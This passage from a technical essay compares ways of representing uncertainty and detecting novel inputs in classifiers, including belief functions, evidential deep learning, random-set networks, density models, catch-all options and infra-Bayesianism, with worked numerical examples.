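Dempster's rule combines the masses from two independent sources. For every pair of sets, one from each source, it multiplies the two masses and assigns the product to the set of options they share. The products from pairs that share no options add up to the degree of conflict, κ. The rule discards this total and divides the remaining masses by 1 − κ.

The division is ordinary conditioning, as an example with two sensors shows. Suppose a second sensor in Denœux's car, which works 80% of the time, indicates "anything else". The two outputs contradict each other, so at least one sensor must be faulty. This rules out the case in which both work, which had a chance of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The remaining cases have a total chance of 0.28, and dividing by this total gives {pedestrian, vehicle} a mass of about 0.64, "anything else" 0.29 and the whole list 0.07.

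In 1979 Zadeh published an example in which the division has a surprising effect. One doctor assigns a mass of 0.99 to a brain tumour (A) and 0.01 to meningitis (B). A second assigns 0.99 to concussion (C) and 0.01 to meningitis. The four products are as follows.

| | Second doctor: C (0.99) | Second doctor: B (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: A (0.99) | Conflict, 0.9801 | Conflict, 0.0099 |
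| First doctor: B (0.01) | Conflict, 0.0099 | B, 0.0001 |

The conflict is 0.9999. Dividing the remaining 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 gives B a mass of 1, so combining the opinions assigns full belief to a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely.

The example is a weaker objection to belief functions than it first appears. Both doctors assign mass only to single options, so Dempster's rule just multiplies the two vectors and rescales the result. A Bayesian who started from equal odds and treated the doctors as independent would do the same calculation and become equally certain of meningitis. The certainty arises because the first doctor gives concussion a zero and the second gives a tumour a zero, which leaves only meningitis. If the three options were films, and two friends each refused to see any film they had rated at zero, the remaining film would be a sensible choice.

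A builder who does not believe the zeros can discount the sources before combining them. In Denœux's description, discounting keeps a fraction α of a source's committed evidence, where α is the source's reliability, and moves the rest to the whole list. If each doctor is 99% reliable, the combined masses are about 0.49 for A, 0.49 for C and 0.015 for B (meningitis), which had a mass of 1 without discounting.

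Discounting could also represent the shoe. Denœux lists a classifier used outside its domain of validity among the sources that may need discounting. Suppose the digit classifier gives the shoe probabilities of (0.83, 0.17), and a separate familiarity check rates the classifier's reliability on this image at 0.05. Discounting leaves masses of about 0.04 on "1" and 0.01 on "7", with 0.95 on the whole list. The resulting belief function reflects both the classifier's probabilities and its reliability rating, but all the information about novelty comes from the familiarity check.

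### An answer outside the list

Smets responded to examples like Zadeh's by arguing that dividing by 1 − κ is justified only if the true answer is certainly among the options, which he called the closed-world assumption. His transferable belief model permits an open world, in which the list of options may be incomplete, so it skips the division and leaves the conflicting mass on the empty set, the set with no options in it. In Zadeh's example, B keeps a mass of 0.0001 and the empty set gets 0.9999, a sign that the patient may have something neither doctor considered.

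Keeping this mass amounts to adding an option N, for "none of these", to every set that either source supports. The first doctor's masses become 0.99 on {A, N} and 0.01 on {B, N}, and the second doctor's 0.99 on {C, N} and 0.01 on {B, N}. These sets all contain N, so nothing conflicts, and Dempster's rule gives 0.9999 to N alone and 0.0001 to {B, N}. The open-world reading therefore assumes that a doctor who supports "tumour" means "tumour, or something not on the list". The reading is wrong if the doctor has excluded everything else.

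Denœux warns that high conflict, meaning a large mass on the empty set, may come from unreliable or dependent sources as well as from a wrong list of options. Ambiguity can also cause it. Suppose two classifiers each give the stroke masses of 0.5 on "1" and 0.5 on "7". They agree completely, yet half of the combined mass falls on the empty set, because half of the products pair a "1" with a "7". With ten such classifiers, 99.8% of it does. A rule that treated a large mass on the empty set as a sign of novelty would flag an ordinary ambiguous stroke. If the classifiers had put all their mass on the pair {1, 7} instead, there would be no conflict, however many of them there were.

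The shoe may produce no conflict. If two classifiers both put all their mass on the whole list, combining them gives the same masses, with nothing on the empty set. Conflict appears only when classifiers put mass on incompatible answers. It can therefore reveal novelty when several classifiers confidently give different answers for an unfamiliar input, but not when they all abstain or all make the same mistake.

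Converting beliefs into pignistic probabilities also removes the empty-set mass. Because these probabilities must sum to one, the conversion divides by the remaining 0.0001 and makes B certain again. A system built on the open-world reading has to check the empty-set mass before this step.

### Evidence counts, vacuity and dissonance

Few neural networks assign masses to arbitrary sets, because a list of K options has 2ᴷ subsets. Subjective logic, a form of reasoning with explicit uncertainty, uses a much simpler scheme that allows mass only on single options and on the whole list. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) explains that each such assignment of masses corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution.

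A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over probability vectors. It has one positive parameter per option, written α₁ to α_K, and S is their sum. The mean probability of option k is α_k/S, and the distribution becomes narrower as S grows. For a coin, parameters of (1, 1) make every bias equally probable. Each head adds one to the first parameter, and each tail adds one to the second. After one head, the ignorant observer has parameters of (2, 1).

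If e_k is the evidence for option k, so that α_k = e_k + 1, the masses are

b_k = e_k / S for option k, and u = K / S for the whole list.

The quantity u is known as vacuity. It is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. A companion measure, dissonance, is high when there is plenty of evidence but different options share it equally. Hu, Ou and colleagues, in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, calculate it from the balance between each pair of options:

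Bal(i, j) = 1 − |bᵢ − bⱼ| / (bᵢ + bⱼ)

The balance between two options is 1 if they have the same mass and 0 if either has none. For each option, the calculation averages its balance with the other options, giving more weight to those with more mass. The dissonance is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by the option's own mass. With two options, the dissonance reduces to (b₁ + b₂) × Bal(1, 2).

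| Dirichlet parameters | Mean probabilities | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (37, 3) | (0.925, 0.075) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| (20, 20) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| (1.1, 1.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The last two rows have the same mean and differ only in vacuity and dissonance. Hu and colleagues make the same comparison with three options. The entropy of the mean is the same for (50, 50, 50) and (1, 1, 1), but the vacuity is 0.02 for the first and 1 for the second. Dirichlet parameters of (1, 1) mean there is no evidence, which is another reading of (1, 1) in addition to those it has in possibility theory.

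Vacuity measures how little evidence there is, which is close to novelty but not the same. The familiar stroke has five similar training examples, three labeled "1" and two labeled "7", which give it parameters of (4, 3) and a vacuity of 0.29. With five thousand examples, its vacuity would be 0.0004. No training example resembles the shoe, so counting gives it parameters of (1, 1) and a vacuity of 1.

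These figures depend on someone deciding which training examples resemble the input. This is easy for coin tosses, since every toss is of the same coin. But images almost never repeat exactly, and a neural network does not keep a count of similar ones. Its outputs may be called "evidence", but whether they behave like counts depends on how the network was trained.

### Evidential deep learning

The best-known method for producing these numbers with a network comes from *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018). It replaces the softmax layer with one that outputs a non-negative number for each option, and treats these numbers as the evidence e_k. If a network gives one of ten digits 40 units of evidence and the others none, then S = 50, so that digit has a mass of 0.8 and the vacuity is 0.2.

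Their training loss is the average squared error that would result from drawing a probability vector at random from the Dirichlet distribution. It works out as a sum over the options of

(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k) / (S + 1),

where p_k is the mean probability and y_k is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. The first term rewards accurate means. The second becomes smaller as S grows, so it rewards more evidence. To keep the network from claiming evidence it lacks, Sensoy and colleagues added a penalty. It takes out the evidence for the correct option and measures how far the remaining parameters are from (1, …, 1). The weight of this penalty rises during training, from 0.1 after the first pass through the data to 1 after the tenth.

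They trained a small network on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on images of letters. In another test, they trained on five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on the other five. The evidential network's predictions on the unfamiliar images were much closer to maximum entropy than those of the Bayesian networks and ensembles they compared it with. Its accuracy on familiar digits was 99.3%, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary softmax network. When they gradually rotated an image of a "1", the softmax network classified it with high confidence as a "2" and later as a "5", while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

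Sensoy and colleagues scored all the methods by the entropy of the mean probabilities, so that the comparison would be fair to methods that have no vacuity. This score is reasonable for ranking the methods, but it does not distinguish (20, 20) from (1.1, 1.1). The letters and held-out photographs also contained no group of familiar but ambiguous inputs. The results are evidence that the training made predictions on unfamiliar images less confident, but they do not show whether vacuity separates novelty from ambiguity.

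The loss itself gives a reason for doubt. Suppose a two-option system is trained on many copies of a stroke, half labeled "1" and half "7", and can give the stroke any parameters. With the penalty at full weight, the average loss is lowest at about (1.12, 1.12), where the vacuity is 0.89. This is almost the same as the table's (1.1, 1.1) for an input with hardly any evidence. More copies do not change the result, because the loss penalizes evidence for "7" on every copy labeled "1", and evidence for "1" on every copy labeled "7". A stroke that everyone labels "1" can still collect unlimited evidence.

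At a tenth of the penalty weight, the best parameters for the ambiguous stroke are about (2.8, 2.8), with a vacuity of 0.36, so the reported amount of evidence depends on this training setting. A real network shares its weights between inputs and seldom reaches the minimum for each one, so its outputs may differ from these values. But the loss still pushes ambiguous inputs toward high vacuity, whereas a builder would want low vacuity and high dissonance.

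### Why the loss cannot fix the amount of evidence

Critics of evidential training trace the problem to the limited information in labels. Suppose every coin in one bag is fair, while in a second bag half the coins always land heads and the other half always land tails. Tossing each coin once gives about half heads from either bag, so the results can't distinguish the two. Most training inputs are like these coins because each has only one label. The labels constrain the mean probability but not how widely the network should spread its belief around that mean.

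Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) add in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that no data could contain the missing information. An input has one true probability vector, even if nobody knows it. A distribution over such vectors describes the learner's knowledge, so there is no true distribution to draw examples from. A suitable loss for ordinary probabilities is lowest on average when the prediction equals the truth, but a predicted distribution over vectors has no true distribution to match.

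They then ask what a loss must achieve when one coin is tossed repeatedly. The learner's uncertainty about the bias should fall as the tosses accumulate, and with unlimited tosses its distribution should shrink to the true bias. The usual loss without a penalty fails the first requirement. It averages the error over biases drawn from the learner's distribution, and for the standard error measures, this average is never lower than the error of the mean bias. The loss is therefore lowest when the learner puts all its weight on a single bias, so after seven heads in ten tosses it would be completely certain that the bias is 0.7.

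A penalty for narrow distributions counteracts this, but the right amount of penalty is unknown. Bengs and colleagues prove that if the penalty's weight is too low, the learned distribution still indicates certainty whatever the sample size, and if it is too high, the distribution does not shrink to the truth even with unlimited data. They acknowledge that their proofs may not cover some weights in between. They also point out that when a coin is fair, random guesses about its bias give hardly more loss than the correct value, so training does little to favor a distribution concentrated on that value. A flat distribution can then mean only that the prediction has little effect on the loss.

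They simulated tosses of a fair coin and of a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. They measured the spread of the resulting distribution on a scale from 0 for a single value to 9.97 for a uniform distribution. For the fair coin, the spread was 0 after ten tosses with a penalty weight of 0.00001, but still 4.87 after 100,000 tosses with a weight of 10.

Weights between these extremes do better than the paper's summary suggests. With a weight of 0.5, the spread for the fair coin is 7.69 after 100 tosses and 2.73 after 100,000, very close to what Bayesian updating from a uniform prior would give. For the 5% coin, the same weight gives 2.71 after 100,000 tosses, compared with about 1.5 for Bayesian updating. A weight of 0.1 is about right for the 5% coin but makes the learner overconfident about the fair one. The correct weight therefore depends on the bias, which the learner is trying to estimate.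 The method also does better in the simulation than the formula in the same paper implies. In the simulation, the spread falls with the number of tosses as it would if the penalty applied once to the whole sample. The formula applies the penalty to every example, so more tosses would not narrow the distribution.

The problem also affects networks that predict numbers. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes losses of the same two-part form for these networks, where the output is a distribution over bell curves. One part rewards accurate predictions and the other discourages distributions that are too narrow.

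The criticism applies to training a network on ordinary labels and then reading its S as an amount of evidence, not to Dirichlet distributions themselves. Someone who starts from a stated prior and counts tosses gets parameters that meet both requirements set by Bengs and colleagues. The result depends on the prior, but less so as data accumulate. The criticism also does not cover every way of obtaining Dirichlet parameters from a network. The possibilistic method DAPPr, for example, starts from how well different models fit the data.

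Vacuity may also work as a plain novelty score. Hu and colleagues used the squared-error loss without the penalty on wrong evidence, and added a term that rewards high vacuity on artificial unfamiliar inputs. A second network, trained alongside the first, generated these inputs, some close to the training data and some far away. In a test with three overlapping clusters of points, entropy was high both where the clusters overlapped and far from the data. Vacuity was high only away from the data, and dissonance was high along the boundaries between the clusters. In the same kind of test, an evidential network without the added term was overconfident far from the data.

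A builder wants this pattern, and it results from the loss. Without the penalty, the loss encourages unlimited evidence for every familiar input, including ambiguous ones, and the added term removes evidence from unfamiliar ones. The resulting vacuity is useless for judging whether five examples of a stroke were enough, but it can still flag the shoe, provided the artificial inputs resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will meet. Hu and colleagues report a 7% improvement over the best competing method on their hardest pair of image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

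### Random-set neural networks

The more recent *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) returns to masses on sets, with a classifier that outputs a belief value for each of a limited number of sets of classes. For ten classes, it uses the ten single classes and 20 larger sets, out of 1,024 possible subsets. To choose the larger sets, the method takes the features that an existing network computes from the training images, compresses them to three dimensions and fits an ellipsoid to each class. It then selects the sets of classes whose ellipsoids overlap most, such as cars and trucks.

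During training, the target for a set is 1 if it contains the correct class and 0 otherwise. Two small penalties push the outputs toward a valid belief function, whose masses are nonnegative and sum to at most 1. After training, the method sets any negative masses to zero and assigns any remaining mass to the set of all classes.

This loss, which Bengs and colleagues did not study, has a similar problem. For each set, the loss is lowest when the output equals the probability that the correct class is in the set, and that probability is the sum of the probabilities of the set's members. If "1" and "7" each have a probability of 0.5, the best output for {1, 7} is 1. The outputs for the two members already add up to 1, so no mass is left for the pair. An ordinary probability vector therefore minimizes the loss, even when the training set is small. Any mass on sets of two or more classes comes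 from the network's failure to reach the minimum, or from how it extends its predictions to inputs it has never seen. This mass may still be informative about novelty, but only experiments can establish that.

Manchingal and colleagues tested the network on five pairs of image collections. They trained every method the same way, without tuning each one, so some competing methods may have performed below their best. The table gives the percentage of cases in which an unfamiliar image scored as more uncertain than a familiar one, where guessing would give 50%. The last column uses a different measure, the gap between the highest and lowest probability that the belief function allows for the predicted class.

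| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Random-set network | Ensemble of five networks | Single softmax network | Mean gap, familiar and unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 94.9 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.007 and 0.260 |
| CIFAR-10 and Intel Image scenes | 97.4 | 94.3 | 87.8 | 0.007 and 0.587 |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 93.9 | 92.3 | 83.8 | 0.001 and 0.070 |
| MNIST and Japanese characters | 96.8 | 95.8 | 94.5 | 0.001 and 0.103 |
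| ImageNet and ImageNet-O | 60.4 | 55.4 | 54.3 | 0.238 and 0.272 |

The random-set network did best on every pair, though often only slightly better than the ensemble. The percentages are based on the entropy of the pignistic probabilities, which sum to one. They show that training on sets produced a better probability vector for this purpose, but give no direct evidence that the masses on sets add anything.

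The gap does depend on those masses. On average, it was far larger for unfamiliar images in the first four pairs, but only slightly larger for ImageNet-O, a collection chosen to be difficult. Individual images varied a lot around these averages. The mean gap for clothing images was 0.070, so at most 14% of them had a gap of 0.5 or more. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore miss at least 86% of the clothing images.

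A large gap can also come from ambiguity. Mass on {car, truck} is a sign of ambiguity between two similar classes, but it widens the gap for "car" just as mass on the whole list does. Manchingal and colleagues, who treat the gap as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, found larger gaps for familiar CIFAR-10 images that the network misclassified than for those it got right. To separate ambiguity from novelty, a builder would do better to record which sets hold the mass, since the gap combines mass on a few similar classes with mass on all classes.

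Many of the same researchers argue for wider use of random sets and credal sets in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025). They recommend these over evidential methods, citing the finding that many evidential losses fail to reduce epistemic uncertainty as data accumulate. They also maintain that a single probability distribution cannot fully express ignorance. They concede that hierarchical Bayesian models, which place probabilities over other probabilities, could address some of their objections, but reply that such models require a great deal of computation for large or open-ended problems.

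## Whether probability over a larger space does the same work

The case for keeping probability is stronger than advocates of random sets concede. A joint distribution over inputs and options can preserve the novelty signal, and the values it gives to the options for one input do not sum to one either.

### The number that conditioning divides out

Let p(x, y) be the probability that the system receives input x and that the correct option is y. Adding these values over the options gives p(x), the probability of receiving x at all. Dividing by this total gives the usual probability vector:

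p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x).

Suppose the digit system reduces every image to one of a million coarse patterns. The table shows each pattern's expected count in a billion images under a made-up model.

| Pattern | Expected "1"s | Expected "7"s | Total | Vector after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean "1" | 4,500,000 | 500,000 | 5,000,000 | (0.90, 0.10) |
| Ambiguous stroke | 400,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 | (0.50, 0.50) |
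| Shoe | 1 | 1 | 2 | (0.50, 0.50) |

A defender of probability can say that the model already had a novelty signal in p(x), which is 400,000 times larger for the stroke than for the shoe. Keeping only the last column discards that signal. Storing the largest joint value, the counterpart of the height, would add little, since with two options it always lies between half of p(x) and all of it. Probabilities also have a meaning that fit scores lack, because a tester can count images to check whether about 0.08% of them show the stroke's pattern.

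But p(x) measures how common an input is, not quite how familiar it is. A textbook case of a disease that affects one patient in 100,000 has a low p(x), even if the system has learned the disease well. An ambiguous input can also have a low p(x). Suppose two equally common classes form bell curves along a line, with their centers six standard deviations apart. The midpoint, where the classes are equally probable, has about 2% of the density at either center. A point three standard deviations from one center, on the side away from the other, has about 1%. A threshold on density would treat the two points almost alike, although only the midpoint is ambiguous. A builder therefore needs both p(x) and the vector, just as with fit scores.

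Most classifiers learn only a vector of class probabilities, so the builder needs another source of information to tell ambiguity from novelty. The main probabilistic remedies are to model the input distribution p(x) directly, add an "other" option, or keep a distribution over models.

### Modeling the density of the input

There are far too many possible photographs to list in a table of patterns. Models of photographs usually give a probability density, which is probability per unit of the input scale. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed that systems reject inputs with low density. Deep generative models, which learn the distribution of whole images, later seemed to make this practical.

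Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a model that computes exact densities, on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on images of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where lower figures mean higher density, new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 color values, so the average gap in log density is about 3,300 bits per image, which means the model gave house numbers a density about 2 to the power of 3,300 times that of new CIFAR-10 images.

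Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and so did an average over five separately trained Glow models. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the house-number images have roughly the same average color values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they lie nearer the middle of the distribution. Making images grayer also raised their density.

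The region where density is highest can contain very few inputs. In a standard bell-curve distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the center, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away because there is far more volume at that distance. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed a test that flags inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. It detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases.

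*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes later work that disputes this explanation and attributes the failures to errors in the learned models. The paper still calls density an unreliable indicator for this purpose. The disagreement depends partly on whether house numbers have any density under the true distribution of the photographs. If they have none, any model that gives them a density above zero is wrong. But adding even slight random noise to the photographs would give every possible image some density.

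Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* how a model can give foreign images a high density but never generate one. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so the model can concentrate a tiny amount of probability in a thin region around them. In a version of their three-dimensional example, 99.9% of the probability forms a flat disc and 0.1% forms a thin needle. If both are 1 unit wide in their broad directions and 0.0001 in their thin ones, the density at the center of the needle is about ten times that of the disc, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle. They therefore count an input as familiar only if it has both a high density and enough directions in which it can vary under the model.

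Density works much better on ordinary tables of measurements than on images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) compared density from a simple generative model with 13 other detectors on 47 data sets, scoring each detector by the chance that it ranks an anomaly as more unusual than a normal example. Density had the best average score, 0.858, followed by 0.836 for the runner-up. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from images to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features.

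The result is useful, but it needs more qualification than the title suggests. Kim and colleagues count density as failing only when most of the other detectors do better by a clear margin. On the yeast data set, density did worse than guessing, but they did not count this as a failure because most of the other detectors did too. They also chose each detector's settings to maximize its average score on these same data sets, so the scores are probably higher than a builder would get without known anomalies to tune on.

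### A perfect density still depends on the coding

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) raise an objection to using density to detect anomalies that better training cannot remove. Suppose a sensor reading x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. A reading of 0.9 has a density of 1.8, and a reading of 0.1 has a density of 0.2. If the sensor stores the square of x instead, every reading has a density of 1. If it stores the fourth power, 0.1 has a density of 50 and 0.9 has a density of about 0.62. Anyone can recover x exactly from either stored number, so all three versions carry the same information, but which reading looks unusual depends on the version used.

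This happens because recoding stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, and density is probability per unit of length. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible recoding can give inputs almost any ranking by density. In two or more dimensions, a recoding can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The typicality test has the same weakness because it also relies on density.

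They acknowledge that engineers rarely choose a coding to defeat a detector. Still, nobody made the choices built into cameras and image formats with novelty in mind. A builder can choose a coding in which distance better matches meaning, such as the features a trained classifier computes.

In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) used density in a classifier's feature space to detect unfamiliar images. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images had a lower density than familiar ones in 87% of comparisons when the two sets looked similar and 92% when they looked very different. The best of six established methods reached 91% and 93%. With ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes, density reached 52% and 64%, compared with 84% and 94% for the best methods. A simple bell curve fitted to the same ImageNet-200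 features did better than the elaborate density model, so some of the failure came from that model and its training, as Järve and colleagues also suspect.

### An "other" option needs its own likelihood

Density ratios do not depend on how x is coded, because stretching the scale changes both densities by the same factor. Comparing p(x) with the density of x among unfamiliar inputs would therefore avoid the problem. This amounts to adding an "other" option, which philosophers of science call the catch-all hypothesis.

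The calculation is simple once someone supplies the numbers. Suppose the developer of the digit system expects ten million images of other things for every billion digits, spread evenly over the million patterns. Each pattern then gets 10 of them. The shoe's pattern has 2 expected digits and 10 expected others, so the probability of "other" is 10/12, or about 0.83. For the stroke, the probability of "other" is about 1 in 80,000. The system therefore separates the two images clearly, even though the three probabilities sum to one in each case.

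But suppose the developer expects the other images to be mainly letters and smudges, and expects only 0.01 of them to have the shoe's pattern. The probability of "other" for the shoe then falls to about 0.005, and "1" and "7" return to nearly a half each. We can't tell from the digit data which expectation is right, because they contain no examples of other images.

A plain threshold on density implicitly relies on the same kind of guess. Järve and colleagues show that this threshold is the best possible detector if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly over the input space. They suggest this as a possible assumption when nobody knows where such inputs will appear. However, a distribution that is uniform in one coding is generally not uniform in another, so the developer has to choose the coding in which to assume uniformity.

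Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a more accurate density can even make detection worse. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow an equally wide curve centered on 2. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same density, so it ranks them as equally unusual. It ranks an unfamiliar input as more unusual than a familiar one about 86% of the time. A model centered much too far to the left ranks inputs by how far right they are, which is the best ranking here, and succeeds about 92% of the time. It does better only because its center happens to be misplaced in the direction away from the unfamiliar inputs.

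Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with an explicit "other" class whose training examples were cups and skyscrapers. It put bottles and cans in the "other" class because they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An "other" class can therefore work well when the builder knows what kinds of unfamiliar input to expect, such as blank pages in a document scanner, but it protects much less against inputs the builder didn't anticipate.

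No method avoids this limit entirely. Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test can beat chance at separating a known source from a completely unspecified one. Fit scores also work only for inputs that the scoring function rates low.

Possibility measures do make it easier to state ignorance about the catch-all. Like the "neither" option in the digit example, "other" can have a possibility of 1 for every input. This assumes nothing about where unfamiliar inputs lie and does not change when the inputs are recoded. A probability density can't be constant over an unbounded range, because it must integrate to one. The builder still has to set a threshold on the fit scores, and if those scores come from dividing a density by its peak, they also depend on the coding.

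### A distribution over models

Another probabilistic remedy is to keep several models, each with a probability, and see whether they disagree. Suppose two equally probable models both give the stroke (0.5, 0.5), but give the shoe (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95). The average is (0.5, 0.5) for both images, so it doesn't distinguish them, but the disagreement between the models does. The usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average vector minus the average entropy of the separate vectors, which is 0 bits for the stroke and about 0.71 bits for the shoe.

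This works only if the models disagree about the shoe. If both give it (0.95, 0.05), the disagreement is zero and the shoe looks like a clear "1". Training does not directly encourage disagreement about shoes, because the models learn only from digits.

More training data can make the method less sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from an existing image network. As they added training images, the range of plausible models narrowed and detection of unfamiliar images got worse, approaching the performance of a single model. The narrowing correctly reflects greater certainty about how best to separate the three classes, but more training images of those classes do not make unfamiliar inputs less common.

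The models can also agree because they are all wrong. Suppose every model in the set describes a coin with a fixed bias, but the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. After 1,000 tosses, a learner that began with every bias equally probable is about 95% sure that the bias lies within 0.03 of a half. It has hardly any epistemic uncertainty, yet it gives the next toss even odds when anyone who noticed the pattern could predict it with certainty. Adding a model with alternating tosses would solve the problem, but someone would have to think of that model. Bayesian updating moves probability among the models in the set and does not check whether any of them is adequate.

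A statistician can make that check separately, for example by testing whether the observed number of alternations would be surprising under every model. This uses probability throughout, but it tests the models rather than giving a probability that one of them is true. The typicality test for images works similarly.

### The Dutch book argument

Some defenders of probability hold that beliefs which break its rules are irrational, however useful they may seem. The best-known argument for this is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The argument has four premises:

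- A person's degree of belief in a claim is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true.
- Someone who finds each of several bets fair will accept them all together.
- Exactly one of the options is true.
- Accepting a guaranteed loss shows that the underlying beliefs are irrational.

Suppose someone sets prices at which they will buy or sell tickets on "1" and "7", and the ticket for the correct digit pays 1. They avoid a certain loss only if the two prices sum to one. If they price each ticket at 0.80, a bookmaker sells them both for 1.60, and they lose 0.60 whichever digit it is. If they price each at 0.05, the bookmaker buys both for 0.10 and collects 1, so they lose 0.90.

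The third premise fails for the shoe because neither ticket pays. A person who sold each ticket for 0.05 therefore keeps the 0.10. Prices of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 on "1", "7" and "neither" are coherent. The argument thus supports adding an "other" option with a probability, but it doesn't help in choosing that probability.

Supporters of imprecise probability, which represents belief by a range or set of probabilities, reject the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the long history of such models. On this view, someone may pay at most 0.2 for a ticket, sell it for no less than 0.7, and refuse to trade at prices in between. They avoid a guaranteed loss as long as at least one probability distribution fits within all their limits. Necessity can serve as the buying limit and possibility as the selling limit. The expert who was at least 40%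 sure of a "1" would buy a ticket on "1" for up to 0.4 and sell it only for 1. Neither the buying prices nor the selling prices need to sum to one across the options.

Refusing to trade can mean giving up a guaranteed profit, as the philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010. Suppose one bet wins $15 if the digit is a "1" and loses $10 otherwise, and another wins $15 if it is not a "1" and loses $10 if it is. Together they guarantee a profit of $5. Someone whose probabilities for "1" run from 0.1 to 0.9, and who accepts only bets that are favorable throughout that range, will refuse each bet when it is offered alone. A supporter of using such ranges can reply that a person who knows both bets are coming should judge the whole plan and accept both. The reply is reasonable, but it means the person can't treat each decision separately.

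### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox gave an argument in 1946 that involves no bets. It starts from requirements on any numerical measure of how plausible a claim is:

- Each claim has one real number as its plausibility, given what the person knows.
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A.
- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A.
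- Different ways of calculating the same plausibility give the same answer.

Cox assumed some further conditions on how smoothly the numbers combine and concluded that every such measure is probability on some scale. Odds, for instance, follow the usual rules of probability once they are suitably rescaled.

Imprecise probability does not meet the first requirement because it uses at least two numbers for a claim. Weisberg's *Varieties of Bayesianism* lists indeterminate probabilities among the alternatives to the standard Bayesian approach. Possibility measures do not meet the second requirement. If "1" has a possibility of 1, "not 1" can have any possibility from 0 to 1. One reason to want this freedom is to represent ignorance, so a defender of Cox has to explain why it is a fault. Cox's theorem also depends on technical conditions. Joseph Halpern published a counterexample with a finite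 number of claims in 1999, and versions of the theorem that avoid it need stronger assumptions.

Neither argument counts against keeping a separate novelty signal. Fit scores of 0.80 for both digits don't contradict each other, just as a person can resemble both parents. The scores are also not prices at which anyone offers to bet. A system can report the coherent vector (0.5, 0.5) together with a height of 0.05, and the height need not obey any rule that governs beliefs about the options.

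The arguments apply when the system turns the height into a belief, such as a 90% chance that the answer is not on the list. Someone could bet on that belief, so it has to be consistent with the probabilities of the listed options. The arguments also apply if a builder uses fit scores directly as odds when choosing an action.

### Infra-Bayesianism

In agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealized agents, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for cases where none of an agent's models describes the world. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduces it as a modification of Bayesian decision theory for environments outside the range that an agent can consider. The agent may have no exact model of its environment because the environment is more complex than the agent, or even contains it.

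Diffractor explains in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that an agent that can't fully model its environment can still learn some of its properties. Suppose the agent receives a stream of bits and learns that every second bit is 0, but can't model the rest. Its hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which every second bit is 0. The agent judges each plan by its worst expected reward over that set, so it will bet on the predictable bits and avoid risking much on the others. If the hypothesis is true, the agent can expect at least the reward it calculated, and often gets more.

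A set of ordinary distributions is not enough once the agent learns from observations. Diffractor shows this with a fair coin. The agent sees the coin, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. In the environment COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side it sees and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads"; if the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says. The agent does not know which environment it is in and has no probabilities for the two.

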